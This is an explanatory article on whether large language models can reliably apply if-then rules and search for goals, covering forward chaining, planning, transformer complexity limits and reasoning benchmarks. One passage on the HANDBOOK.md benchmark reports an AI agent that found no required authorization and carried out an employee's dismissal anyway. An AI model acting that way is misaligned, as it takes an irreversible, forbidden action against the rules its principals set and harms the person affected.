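# Can large language models reliably apply rules step by step and search for a goal?

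## Rules, facts, closure and search

Forward chaining is a method of reasoning with if-then rules. Starting from known facts, a person or program finds a rule whose conditions hold, adds its conclusion to the facts, and repeats until the facts include a goal or no new conclusions follow. State-space search is a closely related method that explores the situations permitted moves can produce until one satisfies a goal. Rule-based programs of this kind go back to the 1970s, when engineers built "expert systems" that could, for example, suggest a diagnosis from a list of symptoms. Planning and logic software still relies on both methods.

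Large language models are neural networks that learn to continue text, and they have no built-in loop that applies the rules of the problem at hand. People still ask them to work out what a regulation implies, follow a refund procedure or plan a series of actions with software tools. Whether they can do this reliably depends on what "reliably" means and on whether they have to name the next step, list everything that eventually follows or find a route to a goal. A problem with only six letters can show these differences.

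### Adding facts until nothing new follows

Suppose that two facts hold, p and q, and that there are four rules:

- p → r
- q → s
- r ∧ s → t
- t → u

The arrow means "if … then" and ∧ means "and", so the third rule gives t only when both r and s hold.

*5.3 Propositional Definite Clauses*, a section of the online AI textbook at artint.info, describes forward chaining as a short loop. The loop starts with an empty set and repeatedly picks any rule whose conditions are all in the set and whose conclusion is not, then adds that conclusion, until no rule qualifies. A given fact counts as a rule without conditions, so in the section's example p and q can be added immediately, and r, s, t and u follow. The loop always stops because each rule can be applied only once. Adding r before s, or s before r, leads to the same final set, because nothing is ever removed and a rule whose conditions are met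 can still be applied later.

The final set, {p, q, r, s, t, u}, is the rule closure, which contains every fact derivable from the given ones by applying the rules any number of times. Logicians also call it the least fixed point, because applying the rules again changes nothing and no smaller set containing the given facts has that property.

Two other questions about the same rules have smaller answers. An immediate successor state is the result of applying one rule once, and here there are two, {p, q, r} and {p, q, s}. The one-round consequences are the given facts plus everything that follows when each rule applies at most once, all at the same time, which gives {p, q, r, s}. This set leaves out t, even though r and s are both present by the end of the round, because rules applied simultaneously can use only the facts present at the start. The second round adds t, the third adds u, and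 a fourth adds nothing. Any of these sets could fairly answer the question "what follows from p and q?", so a test of rule-following has to specify which one counts as correct.

In logic, a procedure like this is sound if everything it derives is a logical consequence of the facts and rules, meaning that it is true in every situation where all the facts and rules are true. A reasoner that concludes t from r alone is therefore unsound. The procedure is complete if it derives every such consequence, so a reasoner that stops after the second round and reports that u does not follow is incomplete.

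Forward chaining is both sound and complete, and the textbook's proofs are short. For soundness, suppose the loop added a fact that does not follow from the original facts and rules, and take the first such fact. The conditions of the rule that produced it were already in the set, so they do follow. Whenever those conditions and the rule are true, the conclusion is also true, so this fact follows after all, which contradicts the assumption. For completeness, imagine a situation in which exactly the members of the closure are true. Every rule holds there, because a rule could fail only if its conditions were in the closure and its conclusion was not, and the loop would have fired that rule. Anything outside the closure is therefore false in a situation that fits all the facts and rules, so it does not follow from them.

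### Starting from the goal

Often we only need to know whether one particular fact follows. A goal test is a yes-or-no check for that fact, and forward chaining can run it after each addition and stop as soon as the fact appears. If the goal is some other letter, such as w, the loop ends without finding it, which shows that w is not derivable. Concluding from this that w is false requires the closed-world assumption, the convention that whatever is neither stated nor derivable is false.

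Backward chaining starts from the goal. To establish u, it looks for a rule that concludes u and finds one that requires t. The rule for t requires r and s, the rule for r requires p, and the rule for s requires q. Both p and q are given, so u follows. If the rule set also held a thousand rules about unrelated letters, forward chaining would draw all their conclusions, while backward chaining would not use them. The disadvantage, as artint.info notes, is that backward chaining may prove the same fact several times where forward chaining proves it once.

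Backward chaining also has to choose among rules that conclude the same fact, and if the chosen rule's conditions can't be proved, it has to go back and try another. A bad order can even make it loop forever. If the rule u → t is added to the example and tried before the old rule for t, proving t requires u and proving u requires t, so a program that always follows the first available rule without checking for repetition never finishes. Forward chaining avoids this problem because t is already in the set when u is added, so the extra rule never fires and the closure stays the same.

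### When rules use up their conditions

So far the rules have only added facts, but actions usually remove some too. For example, buying a ticket with a coin leaves the buyer with a ticket and no coin. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) therefore describes an action by three lists: the facts it requires, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. A state is a complete description of what holds at one moment. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state containing every goal fact.

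If each of the four rules in the example also deletes its own conditions when it fires, the states develop as follows.

| Rule applications so far | Rules that only add | Rules that consume their conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {p, q} | {p, q} |
| 1 | {p, q, r} or {p, q, s} | {q, r} or {p, s} |
| 2 | {p, q, r, s} | {r, s} |
| 3 | {p, q, r, s, t} | {t} |
| 4 | {p, q, r, s, t, u} | {u} |

The same rules fire in the same order in both columns, and u is reachable in both. Any state in which both p and u hold satisfies the goal {p, u}. The final state does so if the rules only add facts. If the rules consume facts, p and u can each be achieved separately but never together, because u requires t, t requires r, and the only way to get r is to consume p, which no rule restores.

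Closure and reachability are therefore different questions. Closure is the set of facts the rules can produce at all, and it does not depend on the order of steps. Reachability is whether some sequence of moves leads to a state where all the goal facts hold at once, and this can depend on the order. For example, applying q → s first reaches the goal {p, s} in one move, but applying p → r first makes that goal permanently unreachable.

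Search methods look for a good order. *Uninformed Search*, a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, gives a single loop that covers many of these methods. The loop keeps a collection of paths, called the frontier, which at first holds only the starting state. It removes a path and tests whether the path's last state satisfies the goal. If not, it adds every one-step extension of that path to the frontier. The methods differ in which path they remove next.

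Breadth-first search takes the oldest path, so it examines every state one move away before any state two moves away, and the first solution it finds has the fewest possible moves. Depth-first search takes the newest path and follows it until it runs out, then returns to an earlier branch. With the goal u and rules that consume the facts they use, it can go straight from {q, r} through {r, s} and {t} to {u} without examining {p, s}. For the impossible goal {p, u}, either method has to exhaust every possibility before it can answer no. The search covers six states if the program remembers where it has been, or nine paths if it does not, because both orders of the first two moves lead to {r, s} and the program then repeats the rest of the route.

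A search method is complete if it finds a solution whenever one exists. Breadth-first search is complete as long as each state has finitely many successors. Plain depth-first search is not complete, because it can follow an infinite branch forever.

Planning programs use the difference between the two versions of the example. If conditions require only that facts be present, never absent, deleting facts can never make a goal easier to reach, so a goal outside the closure is also unreachable when rules consume facts. A goal inside the closure may or may not be reachable under those rules. The version without deletions is much easier to solve. FF, the planner that Hoffmann and Nebel describe, solves it again at every state it reaches and uses the number of actions in the solution to estimate the distance to the goal. FF was the most successful automatic planner at a competition in 2000. At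 the 2004 competition, according to *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011), 12 of the 13 systems that could return non-optimal plans used estimates of this kind.

In the example, the estimate can be badly misleading. For the goal {p, u} it is four actions at the start, although no sequence of actions reaches that goal. After the move to {p, s} it falls to three, which looks like progress. The dead end becomes visible only at {r, s}, where p is gone and the easier version is unsolvable too. FF is designed to recover from such mistakes: it computes each new state using the real actions, including their deletions, and starts again with a complete search if its quick search fails. A language model that reasoned "p is given and u is derivable, so {p, u} can be reached" would also be mistaking closure for reachability, but it would have no such safeguard to catch the error.

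### Written steps and exact solvers

An exact solver is a conventional program, such as a planner or logic engine, that applies rules without error. FF is an exact solver even though it uses rough estimates, because the estimates only influence where it searches, and every move it makes is legal.

The closest a language model comes to running such a loop is writing a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before its answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long chains of thought, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. In the example, a good chain of thought might list r and s, then t, then u, much like a solver's record of its steps.

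Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, note that older expert systems exposed their reasoning as explicit rules that anyone could inspect. A generative model produces its written steps by a partly random process, and those steps can be invalid, or can misrepresent how the model reached its conclusion, even when the conclusion is right. Suppose a model is given p and q, writes that p gives r, r gives t, and t gives u, and correctly concludes that u follows. The second step is invalid because t also needs s, which depends on q. If q were removed from the given facts, the same steps would lead to the same answer, which would then be wrong. A test that marks only final answers could miss this flaw. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer after an invalid step as a failure of reasoning, and count it as a success when a system notices a gap in its own reasoning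 and declines to answer.

### Three meanings of "reliably"

Saying that a model applies rules "reliably" can mean that its average accuracy is high, that its accuracy holds as problems grow, or that it comes with a guarantee. Evidence for one of these may be weak evidence for the others. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim makes sense only with a definition of failure, stated operating conditions, and documented evidence. For rule-following, failure might mean a wrong final answer or any invalid step, and the conditions would include how many rules and rounds a problem may have.

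Most benchmarks report average accuracy, which doesn't show whether a system fails on the same problems each time. A system that always solves the same 90% of problems has the same average accuracy as one that has a 90% chance of solving each problem. Users can learn which problems to keep away from the first system, but the second will solve any given problem five times in a row only about 59% of the time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference with a consistency score. The score for each task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the fraction of attempts in which the system solves it, and these scores are averaged over all tasks. The first system scores 1 and the second 0.64.

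One study ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks, one of general assistance and one of customer service, with random sampling turned off where the model allowed it. Consistency was low for all the models, and those that could solve a task often failed it on some of the five runs. Over those two years, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved only slightly. The reliability score also covers robustness to changed conditions and the ability to predict one's own failures. The two benchmarks are a small sample of what such systems do, and neither isolates rule application, but the result is reason enough not to assume that a model with a high average score is dependable.

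Accuracy on short problems doesn't guarantee accuracy on longer ones. The six-letter example needs four rule applications. A model that performed each one correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get through all four about 96% of the time. On a derivation that needs a hundred applications, it would succeed about 37% of the time. Real errors may not be independent, and a model may catch some of its own, so the actual effect of problem size on accuracy has to be measured. A single average over problems of different sizes hides that effect.

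A guarantee covers every problem within its scope, including those nobody has tried. The soundness and completeness proofs above give forward chaining such a guarantee, provided the program implements the loop correctly and has enough time and memory. The proofs do not show that the rules themselves are right. Testing can refute a guarantee by finding a single wrong derivation, but it cannot establish one, however good the results.

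These differences matter because companies now use language models as agents, which act through software tools, for work governed by written policies. An agent may reach the right outcome without following the required procedure. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark of 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance, starts from an example in which two agents file the same dispute, but only one gives the customer a required notice. A check of only the final outcome could pass both agents.

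*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents follow a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages while handling email, calendars and spreadsheets. In July 2026 the best of thirty model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its maximum reasoning setting, met every requirement in 36.2% of attempts. In tests of the models available a month earlier, allowing one missed requirement roughly doubled the leaders' scores, so many failed attempts had missed only one. In some failures, the agent ignored a rule's condition. For example, one handbook forbade starting an involuntary dismissal without written authorization from either of two named people. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 searched for the authorization, found none, and carried out the dismissal anyway.

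In terms of the six-letter example, the rule fired without its condition being met, and an apology could not undo the action. However, the 36.2% does not measure forward chaining. The textbook account of search in artint.info's *3.2 State Spaces* assumes that an agent always knows which state it is in and what each action will do. An office agent has to work this out from long documents and cluttered inboxes, and many of its failures may begin at that stage, before it applies any rule.

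## What transformers can compute and what training teaches them

How hard it is to work out what follows from a set of rules depends on the form of the rules. Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by how much time or memory a program needs as the input grows. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class, meaning that a program can translate every other problem in the class into it with little computation.

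### How hard chaining and planning are

The easiest case is a set of rules with one condition each, such as p → r and t → u. If each fact is a point on a map and each rule is a one-way road, a fact follows exactly when a route leads to it from a given fact. This problem, directed graph reachability, is complete for a class called NL. An imaginary machine that always guesses correctly when it has a choice can solve any problem in NL with memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. It can follow a route by storing only its current point and guessing the next road.

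Rules with several conditions, like r ∧ s → t, are harder because one route is no longer enough when r and s may each depend on several other facts. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists reasoning with if-then rules of this form, called Horn rules, among the problems that are complete for P, the class of problems that an ordinary program can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The problem is in P because the forward-chaining loop fires each of n rules at most once and needs at most n checks to find the next one, which makes at most about n² checks in total. P-complete problems seem to be the hardest in P to speed up by doing many steps at once, because later steps keep depending on earlier ones.

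Planning with actions that delete facts is harder still. Deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. It is hard partly because the shortest plan can be far longer than the problem's description. For example, 20 switches can represent the digits of a binary number, with moves that can only increase the number by one. Twenty short actions describe these moves, but getting from all switches off to all on takes 1,048,575 moves.

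### What one pass can do

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer computes each new token in a forward pass through a fixed number of layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a longer prompt makes this computation wider but not deeper.

Suppose a goal is 100 rule applications away from the given facts and the network has 40 layers. If each layer applied every rule once, the network would run out of layers before it reached the goal. If each rule has only one condition, the network could go further by joining routes. Once it has established that a leads to b and b leads to c, it can treat a to c as a single link, so the distance it covers can double with every layer. Forty doublings would cover any realistic route, although the network would also need room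 to store all the links. For rules with several conditions, nobody knows a comparable shortcut that always works.

The formal version of this limit uses TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when their width may grow with the input and their gates can compute AND, OR, NOT and majority votes. Merrill and Sabharwal had shown earlier that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single forward pass, provided that the precision of its internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Most complexity theorists believe that reachability and Horn rules lie outside TC⁰. If so, no transformer of this kind can answer all such questions in one pass, whatever its training. The limit does not rule out a network that solves all such problems up to some size.

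### What written steps add

Each token that a model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a chain of thought makes the whole computation deeper. Let t(n) be the number of steps a model may write on an input of length n, and let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many steps. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

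TIME is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve within roughly a given number of steps, and SPACE is the set it can solve with roughly a given number of memory cells. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right.

The left half means that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine by writing one token per step. In the proof, each token records what one step changed in the machine's memory. Attention, which lets a transformer look up earlier tokens, then finds the latest change to the cell the machine is reading. The proof uses an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified network, so it does not exactly describe any existing model.

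The right half limits what a short chain of thought can do. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length n, the model can solve only problems in L, the class that a deterministic algorithm can solve with logarithmic memory, and it probably cannot solve reachability. About n² steps are enough for reachability, because the model can write out a depth-first search. If the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which include forward chaining with Horn rules. Merrill and Sabharwal add that so many passes through a large model would probably be impractical.

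| Task | Complete for | One pass, every size | Written steps growing as a power of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaining with one condition per rule | NL | Impossible unless TC⁰ = NL | Possible |
| Chaining with several conditions per rule | P | Impossible unless TC⁰ = P | Possible |
| Deciding whether a plan exists | PSPACE | Impossible | Impossible unless P = PSPACE |

He and colleagues tested whether writing down steps helps transformers find the combined effect of a long list of rearrangements of five objects, a problem that seems to require step-by-step work. Small four-layer transformers that wrote down the running result after each rearrangement solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased those results before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance, or one in 60. Models that had learned to answer without writing anything did well on short lists but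 failed on long ones.

The researchers also erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models' accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. The drop fits the theory but cannot confirm it, because nobody knows how well the models could do on those problems in a single pass.

### Which limits are proved

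Theorems about idealized transformers show that written steps let them imitate a program, that one pass stays within TC⁰, and that a chain of thought of polynomial length stays within P. Most claims about what transformers cannot do also depend on assumptions that researchers widely believe but have not proved. The claim that one pass cannot solve reachability assumes TC⁰ ≠ NL, and the same claim for Horn rules assumes TC⁰ ≠ P. For a logarithmic number of steps, the corresponding assumptions are L ≠ NL and L ≠ P.

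A transformer that answers in one pass provably cannot solve planning problems of every size. This is because TC⁰ lies inside L, and a classic theorem shows that logarithmic memory is not enough to solve every problem in PSPACE.

AI systems proved several long-standing conjectures in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but the best-known of these proofs neither prove nor refute the assumptions above. In *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow described a batch of OpenAI proofs. One shows that randomness adds no power to programs with logarithmic memory, but this does not settle whether L equals NL. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. This result concerns how many additions and multiplications are needed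 to compute a polynomial called the permanent, and it does not separate TC⁰ from NL or P.

Whether P equals NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, was still an open question on December 3, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). If P and NP were proved different, planning would certainly be beyond a chain of thought of polynomial length, because NP lies inside PSPACE. That would settle one entry in the table, but the entries for chaining would remain conditional.

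Widely held assumptions can also turn out to be false. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) mentions an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a popular conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Merrill and Sabharwal do not rely on that hypothesis, but its refutation is a good reason to keep the word "unless" in the table.

### Shortcuts in the training data

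Training may not find parameters that solve a problem, even when a proof shows that such parameters exist. RuleTaker was an early test of what training does find. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) generated sets of up to 16 facts and 9 rules in English and used a conventional program to work out everything that followed from each set. They then trained RoBERTa-large (about 355 million parameters) to label statements true or false in one pass under the closed-world assumption. Each of their five datasets had 100,000 examples.

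A model trained on problems up to three rule applications deep scored 97.6% on problems five deep. It also scored above 90% on five of six variants of rule sets that other people had written by hand. These results suggested that the model had learned a general procedure, but a model trained only to depth two scored 37.2% at depth five, below the 50% or so expected from guessing. The score was probably below chance because each derivable fact also appeared in negated form, so a model that missed the derivation would get both questions wrong. Clark and colleagues claimed only that their models reproduced a formal reasoner's answers, and left open whether the models were really reasoning.

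Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, showed that high scores can be misleading. Their problems, called SimpleLogic, used Horn rules with one to three conditions and up to 30 adjectives as facts, and needed at most six rounds of chaining. They first set the parameters of a 12-layer model, BERT-base, by hand. The first layer parsed the text, and each later layer did one round of chaining, adding the facts that followed from those it received. This model solved every problem up to depth 10. The theory allows this because a fixed number of layers can be enough for problems with a fixed maximum depth.

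The researchers then trained the same kind of model in the usual way, on problems from two generators. One generator selected facts and rules at random and computed what followed. The other first selected which statements would be true, then selected facts and rules consistent with them. Each produced 560,000 examples and could in principle produce any SimpleLogic problem. A model that had learned forward chaining would do equally well on both sets, but these accuracies show that the trained models did not.

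| Training data | Test data | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Answers first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

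Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to a correlation between the number of rules and the answer. Adding a rule can only enlarge the set of statements that follow, so a given statement is more likely to follow when there are more rules. In the rules-first data, the correct answer was "true" for 92.7% of the problems with 80 rules but only about half of those with 38. A model can exploit this correlation without chaining rules. When they removed most of it from the training data, accuracy at depth six on the answers-first test rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

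Removing every such pattern is much harder, because patterns combine. Among rules-first problems with 15 facts, 58 rules and an average rule length within a narrow range, 99.1% had the answer "true". Balancing the true and false answers for that one combination would require generating at least 55 times as much data. The number of possible combinations is enormous, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that removing all the patterns is infeasible.

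On a simpler task, though, carefully chosen training data made a large difference. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a graph, a starting point and a goal, and asked for the next point on a route to the goal. This is equivalent to choosing the next step in a proof where each rule has a single condition. They measured difficulty mainly by lookahead, the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to identify the correct next step.

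Random graphs mostly had a lookahead of one or two, and a model trained on them did poorly on larger lookaheads, even those that occasionally appeared in its training data. The researchers then designed graphs in which lookaheads were evenly spread and simple shortcuts did not help. A six-layer model with a hidden dimension of only 16, trained on 883 million of these examples, became nearly perfect on new graphs of up to 41 points. It also did well on graphs from the other generators, the kind of test that SimpleLogic models had failed. The researchers found evidence that the trained network used the route-joining method described above. A model trained only on lookaheads up to 12 could still handle 13 and 14, but nothing larger.

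### Larger problems and written searches

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on graphs of different sizes, using 14 random starting points for each size and 236 million examples per run. The share of runs that learned the task fell toward zero as the graphs grew. Making the model bigger did not reliably help on graphs of 31 points.

Letting the model write out a depth-first search made the task easier, and three layers were enough to learn it at every graph size tested. Training still became harder as the graphs grew. Bigger models needed fewer examples but more computation overall. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem guarantees that transformers can represent this search, so the obstacle was learning it. Saparov and colleagues suggested that standard training might never be enough for future transformers, though they allowed that much larger models might behave differently.

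*Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, November 2026) gives a more favourable picture of written search. The study used pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each problem gave the model a stock of resources, a goal and rules for converting some resources into others. Applying a rule used up the resources it converted, so the task tested reachability rather than closure. The training examples were complete written searches, half breadth-first and half depth-first.

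At each state it explored, the model had to list every rule that applied and the successor state that rule produced, and mark whether that state was new or had appeared before. A checking program rejected the answer if the model left out a successor, explored states in an invalid order, mislabelled a state or gave a plan that did not work.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 20,000 problems passed this check on 99.2% of 1,000 new ones. Given eight attempts at each of 200 problems, it produced both a correct breadth-first search and a correct depth-first search for 94.5% of the problems. In separate training runs with 40,000 written searches, the 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 84.1%, and the three larger models reached at least 98%.

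These results do not directly contradict those of Saparov and colleagues. The Qwen3 models were far larger, had prior training and wrote out complete states, while the small transformers had only a list of the points visited so far. The test problems came from the same two levels of difficulty as the training problems. The 99.2% result therefore shows that training can teach complete enumeration on the kinds of problems used in training, but it does not show that the skill extends to much larger ones.

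Li and colleagues also examined 24,000 answers from models of different sizes and stages of training, and located the first mistake in each of the 5,318 failed searches. In about two-thirds of these failures, the model had applied the right rule and computed the right state but had confused a new state with one it had already seen. The models chose the wrong state to explore next only about once in 10,000 opportunities.

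In 767 of these cases of confusion, the researchers had the model continue from just before the error. It produced a fully valid search 16.5% of the time without help, and 44.5% of the time when they told it only whether the next state was new. Even without help, it reached a working plan 87% of the time, so a test that checked only the plan would have missed most of the faulty searches.

In seven of the 1,000 test problems, the final 4-billion-parameter model made its first mistake at a step that required listing a successor. The test involved about 90,000 such steps. If the error rate stayed the same and errors were independent, the model would complete a search with 10,000 of these steps without such a mistake only about 46% of the time. The rate might well rise on longer searches, because the model would have more earlier states to compare against.

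### From small models to frontier models

*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, 2025) compared four small models with some of the leading models of 2025 on problems like those in SimpleLogic. The researchers trained the small models on 40,000 examples with depths from 0 to 7 and tested them on depths from 0 to 11. One test used ordinary adjectives and the other random strings. They expected encoders, in which every token can draw on the whole input, to do better than decoders, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. Most large language models are decoders.

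They also reported AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Design | Accuracy, words | AUC, words | Accuracy, random strings | AUC, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 110 million parameters | Encoder | 71% | 0.76 | 61% | 0.60 |
| BART-base, 139 million | Encoder and decoder | 74% | 0.62 | 55% | 0.53 |
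| Flan-T5-base, 250 million | Encoder and decoder | 76% | 0.66 | 54% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 1.7 billion | Decoder | 73% | 0.50 | 53% | 0.60 |

Roy and colleagues concluded that encoders are more reliable for such problems unless a decoder is very large. Their results only weakly support this. BERT had the lowest accuracy on ordinary words but the highest AUC, while the decoder tied for the highest AUC on random strings. Oddly, the decoder answered 73% of a roughly balanced test correctly even though its AUC was no better than chance. The comparison also included only one small decoder, so its results may reflect that particular model rather than the decoder design.

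The large models, which received no special training for the task, gave more informative results. GPT-5 scored 100% on both tests. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% with ordinary words but only about 65% with random strings. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored about 65% on both, but it was limited to 128 tokens per answer, while the reasoning models were allowed 5,000. The researchers also recorded failed calls as 0, the label for "false", so some failed calls may have counted as correct answers.

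GPT-5's score shows that the failures of BERT and other small models on such problems don't generalize to all transformers. GPT-5 had far more training and could write out its reasoning, while BERT had to answer in one pass. The theoretical limits carry over more readily from small models to large ones, because they apply to standard transformers of any fixed size. But they are much weaker in practice, since they don't rule out success on any problem a user is likely to pose.

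Theorists have so far shown less about learning. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their positive results do not imply that a transformer can learn to use written steps effectively. Li and colleagues cite newer work by Ma and Sojoudi (2026) on the conditions under which transformers can learn depth-first search. The training data and methods of large commercial models are mostly secret, so the main evidence about these models has to come from testing.

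A perfect score on one family of problems does not show that a model can apply rules reliably. The SimpleLogic models scored above 95% at every depth until the researchers changed the problem generator. GPT-5 passed one such test, in which random strings replaced the adjectives. But a depth of 11 is modest, and the DeepRD benchmark tests large models on problems that require much more lookahead.

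## Tests of deduction from given rules

Many tests of large models, like RuleTaker and SimpleLogic, ask whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Guessing gets half of these true-or-false questions right, so since 2022 several research groups have also graded the models' written steps.

### PrOntoQA

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2023) describes PrOntoQA, a program that generates such problems. It first creates three to ten categories, each a subtype of the next, and gives them properties. For example, all cats are carnivores, all carnivores are mammals, and no carnivore is herbivorous. The program then states that an individual, Fae, is a cat, and applies the rules for a set number of steps, or hops. Two hops might lead to the conclusion that Fae is not herbivorous, which becomes the question. A simple grammar turns the facts, the rules and the proof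 into English.

The main version gives the categories invented names such as "wumpus", so a model can't answer from memory. Other versions use true rules about real animals, or real names with mostly false rules, such as "all mammals are cats".

Even problems set in invented worlds can contain a shortcut. In Saparov and He's first problems, the property in the question appeared in only one rule, so a model could find that rule and copy its "is" or "is not" without chaining rules together. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, got almost every answer right on these problems. Saparov and He removed the shortcut by adding a rule that gives the opposite property to an unrelated category.

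Because the grammar is simple, a parser can translate each sentence a model writes back into logic. The program then tries to derive that statement from the given rules and the earlier steps. It classifies the step by whether it is valid, whether it takes exactly one rule application, and whether it stays on the route to the goal. For example, going from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" is valid but skips a step. If the goal is to show that Fae is not herbivorous, going from "Fae is a carnivore" to "Fae is a mammal" is valid but misleading, because it leaves the route. Concluding that every carnivore is a cat is invalid.

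The strictest of the four proof scores requires an unbroken path from the given facts to the goal, in which each step applies a single rule. The others also accept skipped steps, steps that merge two rules into a new one ("cats are mammals"), or both. Under all four, a proof with a sound path can pass even if the model wrote invalid steps elsewhere.

Saparov and He ran their main tests in September 2022, with eight worked examples in each prompt. Of the GPT-3 models they tried, only the largest InstructGPT did better than chance. It did well on problems with one or three hops. On the hardest problems, which had invented names, five hops and rules listed in the reverse of the order needed, it gave a valid proof only 54.5% of the time. Yet in the five-hop problems with invented names, about 93% of its steps were valid by the strict standard and only about 6% were invalid. When a proof failed,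 the first step off the expected route was usually valid but misleading.

In one problem, Alex is a zumpus and the question is whether Alex is hot. InstructGPT correctly worked out that Alex is a tumpus, a wumpus, an impus and a dumpus. One rule was that no dumpus is hot, so one more step would have settled the question. Instead the model concluded that Alex is a vumpus and then a numpus, the last category the rules led to. It then made up a rule that numpuses are jompuses, continued reasoning from it and answered "true".

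The conclusion that Alex is a vumpus follows from the rules, and a forward-chaining program would have derived it too. But the program would also have gone back and applied the rule about dumpuses. Most of InstructGPT's steps were sound, but its search was incomplete because it followed one branch and rarely went back to try another. The further it strayed, the less likely it was to recover.

Two attempts to improve the search made no significant difference. Sampling 40 answers and choosing the proof the model weighted most heavily raised the score from 54.5% to 56%, and worked examples that showed a depth-first search with backtracking raised it to 55%. When the rules matched the real world, the model did much better, and its performance was no worse at five hops than at three. This suggests that it was relying partly on prior knowledge.

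### Deeper, wider and mixed proofs

*Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models* (Saparov, Pang and colleagues, 2023) extended the generator to produce problems that used "and", "or", proof by cases and proof by contradiction as well as if-then rules. The researchers could also vary a proof's depth and its width (the number of premises that each step combines), or mix several kinds of step in one "compositional" proof. Each model had to write the whole proof of a given statement, so it could not score by guessing true or false.

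The study compared GPT-3.5, PaLM, LLaMA and FLAN-T5, and often gave them worked examples that were simpler than the test problem. When the examples were two steps deep, accuracy fell as the test proofs grew from two steps to five. The drop was mostly similar when the examples were as deep as the test proofs, so the main difficulty was depth rather than the mismatch between examples and test. When individual steps involved more facts, the models did fairly well at picking one fact out of a longer list, but only GPT-3.5 could assemble longer lists than its examples had shown.

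Proofs that mixed several kinds of step were easier for the models than earlier research had suggested. Examples that showed each kind of step separately usually worked about as well as examples of mixed proofs, and occasionally better. No model could do proof by cases or proof by contradiction in the expected form without an example, although GPT-3.5 sometimes used another valid rule in place of proof by contradiction. Both methods suppose something that may be false, so they go beyond forward chaining, which uses only established facts.

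These results are for models from 2022 and 2023. By June 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every PrOntoQA question correctly in some tests of up to three hops. The released problems have at most four or five hops, and the original generator cannot make much longer ones because it has only 17 category names. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) therefore uses newly generated problems of up to 64 hops.

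### Telling a model how to chain

The results for o3 and Gemini come from two studies that told models which proof strategy to use. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, tested three models in December 2023 and three more in August 2024. The same researchers added three reasoning models from June 2025 in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (September 2025). Each model received up to 300 problems per prompt, divided between one, two and three hops. The problems included false rules about real categories, and extra rules as distractors.

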